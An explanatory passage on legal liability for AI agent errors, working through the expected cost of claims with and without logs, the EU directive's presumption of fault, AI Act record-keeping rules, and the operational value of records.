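All of these remedies work better with good records, but a company may be better off in court without those records. A careful company's logs may show, for example, that somebody ignored a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's mistake leads to a €100,000 claim. If the company kept full logs, the claimant has a 50% chance of proving the case, so the company expects to pay €50,000. If it kept none, the claimant's chance is only 20%, and the company expects to pay €20,000.

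If q is the claimant's chance of winning when logs exist, r the chance when they don't, and L the size of the claim, then logging reduces the company's expected payment only if r is greater than q. It's worth paying for as long as its cost c satisfies

c < (r − q) × L.

With r at 0.2 and q at 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so this company would avoid logging even if it were free. If a court's presumption of fault when logs are missing raises r to 0.8, logging is worth up to €30,000 for each such claim. The presumption in the EU directive could have this effect, but it applies mainly to evidence that a company has and withholds. Legislators would also have to require records to change the incentive for companies that record nothing, and the AI Act requires them only for high-risk systems.

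The calculation leaves out the benefits of logs outside the courtroom. A company with good records can find the other invoices that went through under the wrong limit, repair the agent, and prove to its vendor that the vendor's software was at fault. If the company runs thousands of payments a month, these benefits may well outweigh the occasional claim that its logs help someone win against it. They matter less to a vendor whose customers bear the losses, and such a vendor has the most to gain from keeping poor records.
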